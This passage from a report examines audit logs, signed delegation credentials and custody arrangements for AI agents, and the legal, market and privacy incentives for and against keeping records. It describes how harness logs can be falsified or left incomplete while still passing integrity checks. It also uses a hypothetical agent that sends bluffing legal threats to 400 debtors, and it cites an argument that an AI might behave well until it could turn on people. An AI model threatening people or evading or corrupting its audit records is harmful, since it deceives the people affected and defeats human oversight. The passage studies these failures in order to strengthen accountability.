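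An identifier does not prove that the user agreed to anything, so *Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes signed delegation credentials. An earlier paper on the same proposal, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), describes three tokens. One identifies the user, another the agent, and a third, signed by the user, authorises the agent to act. The third token refers to the other two, for example by their hashes, so nobody can attach the user's permission to a different agent without detection.

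Now suppose the main agent asks a sub-agent to send some of the messages. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, checks such a delegation chain from the end back to the start. Applied to the lender's mail server, the check might go like this:

1. The sub-agent presents a credential to email 100 listed debtors before 5 p.m. The server checks that the main agent signed it.
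2. The main agent has a credential to email all 400 debtors this month. The server checks that the manager signed it and that the sub-agent's permission is no wider.
3. The manager has authority over overdue accounts. The server checks that the lender's central policy system signed this authority and that it covers what the manager delegated.
4. The server confirms that nobody has revoked any of the three, and only then sends the message.

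Credentials can all be genuine and still belong to different requests. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) therefore adds a check that the sender, the receiver and the authorisation match the same request, and blocks the action if they don't.

A complete chain would make it hard for the manager to deny that the agent was theirs, but it would do less to stop them denying that they gave the instruction. The server can check a list of recipients against a permission, but it cannot as easily decide whether an email is an empty threat. South and colleagues consider ordinary language too unreliable to be the main control, so they suggest that a language model translate the user's wishes into precise rules about files, accounts and other resources for the user to approve. A manager who approved a rule to email 400 people has authorised sending the emails, but has not necessarily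 authorised the bluff in them.

Where the approval takes place also matters. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) works through an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the firm's authorisation server recorded a user's approval of that recipient and attachment at 10:02:11. The agent logged the email three seconds later, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery a second after that, so three separately written records agree. For another email, the only sign of approval is a click in the agent's own chat window, which shows only that the agent's software logged a confirmation under someone's account. The authorisation server has no matching permission, and if its log is complete, that single email disproves the firm's claim.

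### Where the chain breaks between organisations

Within one company, a single system can issue and check all the credentials. But suppose the lender's agent passes the drafting to a marketing company's agent, which asks a mailing company's agent to send the messages. The mailing company may have no reason to trust the lender's identity system, and may describe permissions in different terms.

According to Otsuka and colleagues, no production-ready standard lets every service along such a chain trace it back to a person. The common method for exchanging login tokens can record who acted for whom, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that it does not narrow the permission at each step. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal result that a single unverifiable agent undermines the verification of every agent downstream.

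Many websites cannot receive these credentials. Sweeney (2026), an engineer building a delegation product, gives the example of a consumer's agent that shops on several retail sites. On some of them, the only proof of identity is a session cookie, the small file that keeps a user logged in. The shop cannot tell from the cookie whether the customer or the agent placed the order.

The companies may also disagree about what happened. For example, the marketing company's log may contain a request to "mention legal action" that is missing from the lender's log. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) observes that neither log settles such a conflict and proposes a verifier that both sides accept. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists whose evidence should govern as an open research problem.

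### The draft standard

A shared format would make logs from different companies easier to compare. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The table compares it with the research prototype.

| | Agent Flight Recorder | Agent Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Encrypted, with a hash in the log | Hashes only, with any raw data in a separate system |
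| Structure | Hash chain and Merkle trees | One hash chain per session, with a closing record |
| Who writes it | A recorder that intercepts tool calls | The agent or a separate component |
| Outside anchor | Public blockchain | Optional timestamp from an outside service |
| Evaluation | Mostly synthetic tests | None in the draft |

Two features of the draft directly affect deniability. It requires the software to log some decisions before they take effect, including any refusal to allow an action. A record written afterwards cannot prove that the action had to pass a check first. The draft also recommends that a component other than the agent write the log in more secure deployments, and that the first record state whether the agent or another component writes it.

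When privacy law requires a record to be removed, a "tombstone" replaces it, giving the time, the reason and the original hash. The next entry no longer matches the one before it, but checking software can use the stored hash to accept the break. A lender could delete an embarrassing instruction this way and cite privacy as the reason. The gap would stay visible, but someone would have to ask whether the reason was genuine.

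The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. It is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard. AIMS, a competing draft on agent identity, is now the official work of an IETF group, though it is also unfinished. According to Zhao, AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records, but their minimum fields include the action an agent requested without details such as the recipient. A log with only those fields could show that the lender's agent sent an email, but not to whom.

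In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF to form another group to link users' wishes to agents' actions across organisations. The group was still a proposal in late May.

### Events that never reach the log

All of these designs protect entries already in the log. That does not ensure completeness, the property that every relevant event reached the log, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not promise it. If the lender's agent sends a message by a route that bypasses the recorder, the log will contain no trace of it and will still pass every check.

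Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, showed that a log's hash chain can verify even when the records were false from the start. They added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent's harness, the program that passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the log. They then made the harness leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

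They found a similar fault in software they had not altered. In 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

Careful reading does not reliably expose an altered record. When Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each, a majority of human readers spotted the change in 37% of them and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered originals. Keeping a second record worked better. A program outside the harness logged the messages to and from the model, the processes that ran and the files that changed. Comparing the two mechanically caught all 28 false records. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations with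 no false alarms.

The second writer has to watch actions as well as messages. In one experiment, the harness told the model that a failed software test had passed, so the record of messages contained the lie. The separate record of processes exposed the lie in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. For the lender, this suggests comparing what the model drafted with what the mail server sent.

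Zhao gives a simple proof that a second source is necessary. In one version of the morning at the lender, the agent sent 400 messages with approval. In another, it also sent a 401st without approval, and the log omitted it. The log is identical in both versions, so no test of the log alone can distinguish them. If the mail server recorded 401 messages, its records would show that one is missing from the log.

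The same reasoning applies to the manager's denial. A log with no order to threaten anyone supports the denial only if every instruction had to pass through the log. But a single logged order could defeat the denial even if half the log were missing.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the recorder in a protected part of the processor that can prove to outsiders which code is running. This would make it harder for the lender to bypass the recorder without detection, but an attacker who obtained the hardware's secret keys could still defeat the protection.

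### Accurate logs of the wrong thing

An entry can also be false when it is written. An intruder or dishonest administrator who controls the machine can invent new entries, and the chain will preserve them just as it preserves true ones. Frequent anchoring limits how much of the existing log they can rewrite. With one event per second and batches of 100, they can rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds before the takeover. But anchoring doesn't stop them from adding false entries afterward, so if they take over at 09:04, the entry from 09:05 may be false.

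An audit record can be false even when no one intends to deceive. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a shared workspace whose software reported that a user had successfully delegated authority when the step had failed, so the audit record showed a delegation that had never taken effect.

Other instructions never enter the computer. The manager might ask an administrator over lunch to relax the rule on legal threats. The log would show that the administrator changed the rule, but not that the manager had asked for the change. A court could still use the log to identify the administrator and question them.

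The hardest case arises when the log is complete, nobody has altered it and the credentials lead back to the manager. The log contains the manager's instruction, "Lift recovery to 60%", but the parties can still argue about what the manager meant. Zhao accepts that even a full set of records cannot establish what a user understood or intended.

### Who could suppress the log

Custody means physically holding a log and the keys needed to read it. The entries in this table are inferences from how the systems work.

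| Custodian | Who could suppress the log | What might survive |
|---|---|---|
| User | The user alone | Records at the services the agent contacted |
| Deployer | Anyone who controls the deployer's systems | Anchored hashes, the provider's copies and messages that others received |
| Provider | The provider, or a customer who chooses terms without storage | The deployer's own log |
| Independent third party | The third party, for what it has received; the deployer, for what it never sends | Entries delivered before the dispute |

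A log gives outsiders the least assurance when the user keeps it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents such as OpenClaw run in an environment that the user controls, whereas a hosted service controls more of the environment. MJ Rathbun's owner could decide which files to keep and which to show Shambaugh.

If the lender holds the log, the manager may be unable to delete it without help from the IT department. This is useful when the manager and the lender blame each other, but it does little for the debtors when both want to delete the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues more generally that outsiders must still trust an operator who keeps the log in its own systems, even if nobody can edit it unnoticed.

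The provider's own records can be a valuable check on the log. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own record exactly. But a provider sees only what passes through its model or service, and it may want to hide its own mistakes. Some customers also buy zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, so there may be no second copy.

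An independent custodian has less reason to protect the lender, unless it depends on the lender's fees. A timestamping service that holds only the log's hash can expose a forged log but can't supply the missing original. A custodian with full copies and keys can supply it, but holding records of 400 people's debts raises questions about who can see them and how long to keep them.

Dividing custody is safer because no single party can then remove all the evidence. The lender could keep the encrypted entries, an outside service could keep the roots, and the mail server's operator could keep its own delivery records. The lender could still stop the recorder before the messages went out, so Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest having an outside party watch for missing or late roots. If the lender had promised to publish a root every minute and the last appeared at 09:04, the watcher could show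 that recording stopped three minutes before the agent sent 400 threats, but could not recover the missing entries.

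## Market incentives for and against keeping records

Recording 400 messages and anchoring the log costs the lender a few cents, so cost explains little about who keeps a log. The lender will care more about how a log would affect its chances in a lawsuit, and whether insurers, customers and business partners treat it worse for not having one.

### What a missing log is worth

The following numbers are invented. Each year, a principal has a 5% chance of a dispute over something its agent did, and it loses $10 million if a court finds it liable. A guilty principal is certain to lose if a log exists. Without one, it has a 30% chance of losing on the remaining evidence. The missing log may also count against the principal, through an adverse inference or a jury's suspicion. Let *q* be the chance that the missing log makes the principal lose a case it would otherwise have won.

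Without a log, the guilty principal loses with probability 0.3 + 0.7*q*. Its yearly gain from having no log is therefore

0.05 × $10 million × (1 − 0.3 − 0.7*q*) = 0.05 × $7 million × (1 − *q*)

An innocent principal whose log would clear it always wins if it has the log, but without the log the court cannot tell it from a guilty principal, so the two are equally likely to lose.

| *q* | Guilty principal's yearly gain from having no log | Innocent principal's yearly loss from having no log |
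|---|---|---|
| 0 | $350,000 | $150,000 |
| 0.5 | $175,000 | $325,000 |
| 1 | $0 | $500,000 |

American courts usually impose no sanction on a firm that never switched logging on, so *q* may be close to zero for the lender.

Few firms know in advance which kind of principal they will be. Let *g* be the chance that the log would prove the firm guilty if a dispute arose. With a log, the firm loses with probability *g*, and without one it loses with probability 0.3 + 0.7*q*. A log therefore improves the firm's odds if *g* is below 30% when *q* is zero, or below 65% when *q* is 0.5. Even a firm that expects to be at fault in some disputes has reason to keep a log, as long as it expects to be at fault less often than a court would rule against it without one.

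This overstates the value of logs, because a log may fail to clear an innocent principal. Suppose the manager meant "Lift recovery to 60%" as a call for more phone reminders, but 40% of the time a court would read it as an invitation to bluff. At *q* = 0, the innocent lender loses 40% of such cases with the log and 30% without it, so it saves $50,000 a year by keeping no log.

### Why silence can look like guilt

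If innocent firms produce their logs, people may start to assume that firms without logs are guilty. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers how such suspicion can push nearly every seller to reveal its quality, even if no law requires it.

An article on VoxEU, a website where economists summarise their research, explains the argument with restaurant hygiene grades. Restaurants with an A put it in the window. Customers then assume that a restaurant showing no grade has a B or worse, so the B restaurants gain by showing theirs, and the C restaurants follow. Eventually only the worst restaurants show nothing, and customers infer that their grades are bad. Economists call this process unravelling.

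The same process could work on agent logs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five lenders buy insurance against damage by their agents, and that their claims average $50,000, $100,000, $150,000, $200,000 and $250,000 a year. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges each of them $150,000. The two safest lenders show the insurer their logs and get cheaper cover. The other three now average $200,000, so the $150,000 lender shows its logs too. The insurer then charges the last two $225,000, and the $200,000 lender follows. The riskiest lender ends up with a premium of $250,000 even if it withholds its logs, because the insurer can infer its risk from the fact that it withheld them.

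The example so far has assumed that showing a log costs nothing. If it costs $60,000 a year, the two safest lenders still show theirs, but the $150,000 lender would pay $210,000 in total if it did, compared with $200,000 if it didn't. Three of the five lenders now withhold their logs, and the insurer cannot tell the middling lender from the worst. Computing would cost far less than $60,000, but staff time, removing debtors' details and exposing business methods might cost that much. The lender's opponents in a later lawsuit may also obtain a log that it shows to its insurer.

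*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) traces this limit to work from the early 1980s. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that costs do not always stop the unravelling. All firms may still disclose if outcomes have heavy tails, meaning that extreme results are fairly common. If a few agents cause enormous losses, an insurer will charge firms that withhold their logs so much that even a firm with high disclosure costs would rather disclose. The paper also allows for costs that only the firm knows. For example, a clinic may refuse to show its agent's log because it contains patients' details, and an insurer can only guess whether that is the real reason.

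An honest firm may also lack records. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) reviews several models in which unravelling fails because a sender cannot prove that it lacks evidence. If half of all lenders have no log because their software came with logging switched off, a lender with an incriminating log can pretend to be one of them. This excuse becomes less believable as more products keep logs by default, or if the software keeps a settings history that outsiders can check.

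People are also less suspicious than the theory requires. In laboratory games, one player learned a number and could reveal or hide it, but could not lie about it. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, report that players revealed high numbers and hid low ones, and that many of those guessing were not sceptical enough when a number was hidden. Guesses improved when players got repeated feedback or learned how often people revealed each number. A debtor who receives one threatening email lacks the repeated feedback that an insurer gets from handling thousands of claims.

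A log also differs from a hygiene grade because the lender has to decide whether to keep it before knowing what it will contain, whereas a restaurant knows its grade before deciding whether to show it. The lender can later choose whether to show the log to insurers and customers, but if the debtors sue, discovery can force it to hand over the log even if the contents are damaging. A cautious firm may therefore prefer not to keep one, which adds to the number of honest firms with nothing to show.

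### When neither side wants to know

Unravelling also requires a counterparty who asks questions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) considers a more basic record than a full log, one that ties each AI action to a human principal. The paper predicts some voluntary demand for this record, because a firm that extends credit or signs a contract will want someone to sue if the deal goes wrong. But it gives four reasons why the market will not be enough.

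Some victims, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, never choose whom they deal with. The 400 debtors had little more choice, since nobody asked them whether an agent could write to them. Some agents will present false credentials. Sometimes both sides want anonymity, as when a money launderer deals with someone who doesn't want to know where the money came from. Businesses with no bad intentions may also skip the check because it costs money, slows down sales and drives away customers who won't identify themselves. They may also expect less blame for something they didn't know about.

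Some 2026 data from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots, fit the last of these reasons. The company classified most AI agent sessions on its customers' sites as legitimate. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026), which VentureBeat labels as contributor content, reports that 97.7% of those legitimate sessions carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. Sites would lose a lot of honest business if they blocked every anonymous agent, so each has a reason to let such agents in.

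Arbel and colleagues propose eventually making identification compulsory through a new kind of company, the "A-corp". AIs would run it, but it would need identifiable human owners on a public register. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions, including those of helper agents, would need a digital certificate that investigators could trace to the owner. Agents would have to present their credentials in any economically significant deal, and businesses would have to check them or risk sharing liability. The other party would not normally learn the owner's name, much as a shop can accept a valid card while the bank keeps the cardholder's details.

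This would largely end the "It was not my agent" denial, unless the registered owner was a front for somebody else. An A-corp also could not argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority, because the law would treat everything done with its credentials as its own act. But the lender's manager could still say "I never told it to," as with signed delegation credentials.

Limited liability raises a more serious objection. Arbel and colleagues favour it, partly to encourage people to use A-corps, so an owner would normally risk only what the A-corp holds. Suppose the guilty principal in the payoff model puts its agent in an A-corp with $1 million. Even if the audit trail makes it certain to lose, its expected loss is 5% of $1 million, or $50,000 a year, compared with $150,000 for an anonymous principal with no log at *q* = 0. The guilty principal would therefore prefer to register, and its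 victims would collect a tenth of what it owed them.

Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already reach owners in some cases, such as when they leave a company with too little money to cover its likely debts, and that lawmakers could remove the limit if it worked badly. They also answer three broader objections. The first is that they treat AIs as people, and they reply that they assume only goal-directed behaviour, not feelings. The second is that an AI might behave well until it had gathered enough resources to turn on people. They argue that assets held openly are easier to confiscate than hidden ones. The third is that A-corps might come to own much of the economy. They reply that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, which assumes that people would keep enough political power to do so.

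### The danger of writing down a danger

Fear of liability also discourages firms from recording risks before any harm occurs. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a 2016 guide from the legal website FindLaw, which warns companies that a well-meaning engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design flaw may later be used against the company. The paper also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 decision about a fire in a Ford Pinto, as a case in which Ford's internal discussion of risks helped its opponents.

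If the lender follows such advice, it may lose a safeguard as well as a record. The legal-threat warning that the manager dismissed would look worse in court than no warning, so a lender worried about lawsuits might switch off the screening software. A later manager who would have heeded such a warning would then not receive it.

Casper and colleagues think the incentive would reverse if developers had to write risks down and outsiders could read the result. They call this the "7D effect", short for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds". A developer that must document its safety work has a reason to do work that will look good to those readers. One of the 15 rules they propose would let courts compare a defendant's documents with those of similar companies. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed in February 2025 had such a rule.

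Companies may object that the documents would lead to more lawsuits and stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that this could happen, but reply that it would happen because the evidence had persuaded people. Their claim that firms suppress documents is less well supported, because they cite a legal guide and a court case, which illustrate the incentive but don't show how often firms act on it. They are also writing about companies that develop AI, while the lender only uses it.

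### What providers sell

Providers sell both record-keeping and ways to avoid it, sometimes to the same customer. In 2025, OpenAI's standard terms for developers let it keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, but approved customers could have zero data retention instead. Temporary chats in ChatGPT disappeared from the user's history, but OpenAI could keep them for up to 30 days. The enterprise versions of ChatGPT and Claude gave administrators tools for auditing employees' use. A firm can also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. It then sends nothing to a provider and decides what to keep.

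These terms change often, and buyers may not know what they have bought. In *Ephemerality And Managing Records In The Age Of AI*, a guide from the law firm Jones Walker, Ramsden (2026) notes that AI vendors often don't keep key information by default, or keep it in forms that the customer can't easily control. Ramsden considers non-retention proper if a firm has chosen it under a sensible policy. The problem arises when a firm cannot say whether it excluded the information on purpose, deleted it on schedule, lost it despite a duty to keep it or never had access to it. Ramsden therefore advises customers to secure, before any dispute, contractual rights to export, preserve and delete their data.

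Most agent software produces logs, but engineers designed them for fixing faults. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a deployment in consumer finance, where American law requires a lender that refuses credit to give its actual reasons. None of the agent frameworks could produce a suitable record of each decision without extra software. The deployment also had to record messages between agents, because logs of model calls alone did not show which documents had influenced each decision.

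*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) found a similar imbalance in 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37 documents, but two clearly described how to recover from a mistake and only one clearly described how someone could challenge an action. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, and a system may have controls that its documents leave out. Still, a buyer who relied on such documents would learn much more about how to watch an agent than about how a debtor could complain about it.

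### Secrecy, security and deniability

A provider cannot tell from its sales figures why firms buy zero data retention, because at least three motives lead to the same purchase.

| Motive | What the buyer fears | What the buyer could still accept |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The provider, a rival or the public reads the content | A full log on the buyer's own servers |
| Security | A thief steals a large store of data | A short-lived or encrypted log |
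| Deniability | Someone ties an instruction to the person who gave it | A log without instructions, approvals or names |

The records buyers keep after the purchase are better evidence of their motives than the purchase itself. A hospital that buys zero data retention and then keeps its own encrypted log wants secrecy or security. If a lender buys it and keeps delivery records and error reports but disables the storage of instructions and approvals, deniability is a more likely motive. A provider could test customers' motives by offering zero retention with a free tamper-evident log that only the customer can read. Customers who wanted only secrecy would have little reason to refuse the log, although some would still worry about thieves, storage or future lawsuits.

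There is little direct evidence of demand for deniability. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring it, with a survey of 100 professionals in 21 countries who worked with algorithmic systems, though not specifically with AI agents. Sixteen percent said their organisation had to record information it would prefer not to, and 23% said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping.

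Neither figure separates deniability from other motives. An organisation may dislike recording something because of privacy law or cost, and one respondent said that some employees avoided the system because they were not good with technology. Most respondents had no more than five years' experience, so they may not have known why senior managers wanted or opposed a record. The figures may also understate the demand for deniability, because people who want it have a reason not to tell a researcher.

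The laboratory evidence is mixed too, since vague instructions made people in Köbis and colleagues' experiments cheat more but not delegate more.

Many gaps in the record probably come from carelessness. Stojan cites a February 2026 Arkose survey of 300 business leaders, in which only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. A note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that 68% of organisations could not reliably distinguish agents from people in their logs. The Arkose survey comes from a vendor, and the note combines vendor-sponsored surveys that used different methods. Its publisher also describes it as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed. If the figures are even roughly right, a manager who wants deniability often already has it, because the employer has put agents and people on the same accounts.

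### Who pushes for records

Insurers pay for damage, so they have reason to want evidence about its causes. For years, ordinary liability policies covered losses involving AI because the wording did not mention it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that this began to change in January 2026, when the organisation that drafts standard wording for many American insurers introduced optional exclusions. One of them removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. In cyber insurance, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most insurers were clarifying their wording rather than adding exclusions. They had little claims history for setting prices. Standard policies also assume a security breach, but an agent can cause a loss using access that its owner gave it.

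Several companies hope to fill the gap with monitoring. Harbor, a startup that had just raised $10 million, plans to watch every agent a client runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026). Erin Kenneally says that many firms have lost cover for AI without noticing (Hinton, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, 2026). Her company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risks, so it stands to gain if firms take that warning seriously.

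The clearest link between insurance and logs is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from a company that also arranges insurance for them. The standard calls for firms to keep logs of an agent's processes, actions and outputs "where permitted", to help with investigations and audits, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. Because the company writes the standard, accredits the certifiers and underwrites the insurance, the cybersecurity expert Lenny Zeltser has compared it to credit rating agencies, which take fees from the businesses they rate. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports the founders' answer that the company earns less when insured agents cause losses.

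Insurers have divided interests in logs. Before selling a policy, an insurer wants logs so that it can set a price. But once the 400 threats have gone out, the log may help the debtors win their claims, which the insurer would have to pay. If the log shows that the manager meant to deceive people, however, the insurer may be able to refuse to pay, because liability policies commonly exclude deliberate harm. A lender that expects its insurer to look for such proof has a further reason not to keep a log. The new exclusions for generative AI could have a similar effect, since a firm without that cover would rather not hold proof that an AI wrote the offending message.

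Auditors and business customers can make records a condition of doing business. Ramsden expects them to ask which system a firm used, what information it received, who reviewed the output and what the firm then did. Few seem to have been asking when Chappidi and colleagues ran their survey, in which 11% of respondents had received queries or challenges about their records from outside organisations.

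Payment networks are in a stronger position, because they can refuse to complete a purchase. On 5 March 2026, Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent, a system it introduced with Google. It combines the customer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction in one tamper-resistant record. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, explains that customers confirm their intent with a biometric check, such as a fingerprint, before the agent can buy anything. PYMNTS reports in *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* that all parties can consult the record if a dispute arises.

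This works against deniability because a customer who disowns a purchase can leave the shop or the bank with the loss, so they, unlike the money launderer's counterparty, want to know who authorised the deal. The man whose agent agreed to a 24,000-franc sponsorship in Davos would have had a much clearer case under such a system, whether for or against him. But the system covers only purchases, so it would not have covered the lender's agent, which only sent emails.

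Firms also want records for their own purposes. In Chappidi and colleagues' survey, 74% of respondents said their organisation kept records to monitor or improve its system's performance, and 65% said it did so to check that the system worked correctly or to find faults. These benefits can outweigh the value of deniability. In the payoff model, when *q* is 0.5, having no log is worth $175,000 to a guilty lender, so the lender does better to keep a log that saves it $200,000 a year in troubleshooting.

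The manager has different incentives, because the lender would pay most of the $10 million, while the manager may get a bonus for reaching 60% and may lose their job if the log shows how. Staff who want to avoid the lender's log often can. Stojan reports a survey for BlackFog, a security vendor, in which 49% of employees used AI tools their employer had not approved. Most of them may just want to work faster, since 71% thought the productivity gains outweighed the risks to data, but their employers' logs will not include what they do with those tools.

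Others stay on the official system and change what it contains. One of Chappidi and colleagues' respondents described coworkers "performing mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. A tamper-evident log would have recorded both sets of changes and when they were made.

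## Privacy reasons for refusing a log

Many people refuse a log to protect their privacy, not because they have something to disown. Unlike the lender's agent, which does one job, a personal agent may handle its user's email, money, appointments and medical questions, so a complete log of its work would describe most of that person's life.

Even a routine request can bring in private material. Pirch and colleagues describe a user asking an agent like OpenClaw to put next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The agent fetches the user's location from its long-term memory, perhaps with stored preferences and earlier conversations, and adds them to a running list of messages. It also adds each tool result and piece of intermediate reasoning, although the user may see only the final answer. Anyone who keeps the whole list to check the spreadsheet also keeps the user's location and any other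 personal information the agent retrieved.

OpenAI (2025) told a court that people bring ChatGPT their household budgets, their wedding vows and their questions about a relative's illness. An agent's log would add the payments the agent made and the emails it read. It would also preserve things the user decided against, such as a resignation letter they drafted but never sent. The bank or the email company already holds much of this information, but a log puts it in one place, in order, next to the reasons the user gave.

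### Who else might read it

Suppose a woman is planning to leave an abusive partner. Her agent finds a shelter with room for two children, opens a bank account and books a train. If her partner knows her password, he can find the shelter's address and the train's departure time in the log. A tamper-evident log may be worse for her than an ordinary one, because deleting the entries leaves a visible gap, which he will ask about if he finds it.

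A journalist's agent arranges a meeting with an official who has documents about a ministry. A calendar entry and a phone number in the agent's log could be enough to identify the official, even if the log contains none of their conversation. The official trusted the journalist but never agreed to the log.

If an insurance clerk uses her employer's agent all day, her manager can see from the agent's log how long she paused, which rules she looked up twice and what she asked about her own back pain at lunch. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, AEPD, warns that logs about users can turn into "hyper-surveillance". It adds that a language model serving many tasks can collect information from all of them, including information about people unconnected to any of the tasks.

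Thieves have good reason to attack these agents, which hold passwords and can open files. Pirch and colleagues count more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenClaw since its release in November 2025, five of them critical. Investigators also want the records. Jones reports in *What Your Client Searches in AI Makes Headaches for Litigators* that after a wildfire in Pacific Palisades, California, authorities cited images attributed to ChatGPT as part of the evidence against a suspect. Most people would probably support that use, but a government looking for the journalist's source could make the same kind of demand.

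### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses several of these worries with legal duties. Article 5 requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them (purpose limitation), to use only the data those purposes need (data minimisation), and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary (storage limitation). Article 17 lets people demand erasure of their data in certain circumstances. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so someone running an agent at home may be exempt, though a company providing the agent normally isn't.

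If the lender were in Madrid, it would need a legal basis for its log. Consent is a poor basis, because people can withdraw it at any time and nobody asked the 400 debtors. The contract basis covers only processing needed to perform a contract, and legal obligation applies only if EU or national law requires the record. That leaves legitimate interest, which requires the lender to name its interest, show that the log is necessary for it, and weigh that interest against the rights of the people in the log. The AEPD accepts this basis for security processing that is necessary and proportionate.

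The lender could probably justify keeping the manager's instruction and approval, since it may have to answer complaints about them, but it would struggle to justify keeping every reply from the debtors. If a debtor writes that she can't pay because she is having chemotherapy, the log contains health data, which the lender is not allowed to keep without a further legal justification.

AEPD illustrates minimisation with an agent that has to find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the list or ask the organiser about that one person. If the agent downloads the list and the software logs every tool result, the log also records all the other guests. An agent that collects less data therefore produces a less intrusive log, without reducing accountability.

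The guidance supports logs for audits and for deterring abuse, and recommends recording the sources an agent consulted and the information it processed. But it advises against storing the content of requests in shared components, such as the language model. Each business process would instead keep its own log, with pseudonyms for users and a fixed expiry date. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, has gone less far. According to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026), the ICO suggested in a report that organisations may need a separate system to monitor agents' logs and intervene. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report was not formal guidance.

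Data protection law can also work against deniability. The AEPD says that a person's access request might cover a user's prompt if the prompt sets off operations on that person's data. A debtor in Madrid could then obtain the prompt "Lift recovery to 60%" without suing. Article 17 of the GDPR does not require the lender to erase data it needs for legal claims, and Article 18 lets debtors insist that it keep data they need for theirs. Both provisions weaken a manager's argument that the GDPR is a reason to delete the log after a complaint.

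### Erasing an entry nobody can change

A tamper-evident log is awkward for anyone who has to erase part of it. A lender that keeps its own log can replace a deleted entry with a marker called a tombstone, but an entry on a public blockchain may be impossible to remove. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, conceded in its 2025 draft guidelines that actual deletion there "might be technically impracticable", as quoted in PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines*.

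The EDPB advises keeping the content elsewhere and putting only a reference, such as a hash, on the blockchain. But 2B Advice's *Blockchain and GDPR* (2025) stresses that the board treats even hashed or encrypted data as potentially personal. If an entry is short and predictable, a guess about it is easy to check against its hash. Someone who suspects that an entry reads "Maria Ruiz owes €1,200" can hash that sentence and see whether the result matches. Adding a long random number to the entry before hashing prevents this, as long as whoever erases the entry also erases the number.

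The alternative is to destroy the key to an encrypted entry, as the Agent Flight Recorder allows. This method, called crypto-shredding, makes every copy and backup unreadable at once. IAPP's *EDPB releases reports on CEF, anonymization stakeholder workshop* reports that regulators checking how organisations handled erasure requests found problems with deleting data from backups, and that some organisations used weak anonymisation instead of deletion.

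Whether crypto-shredding counts as erasure is unsettled. Verdict argues that data nobody can read is effectively deleted. Verraes (2019), in *Eventsourcing Patterns*, raises the legal question without answering it, and warns that encryption that is unbreakable today may be broken later. A recipient may also have kept a decrypted copy. The EDPB adopted its final guidelines in July 2026, but Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticises them for not clarifying when encryption or hashing makes data effectively anonymous.

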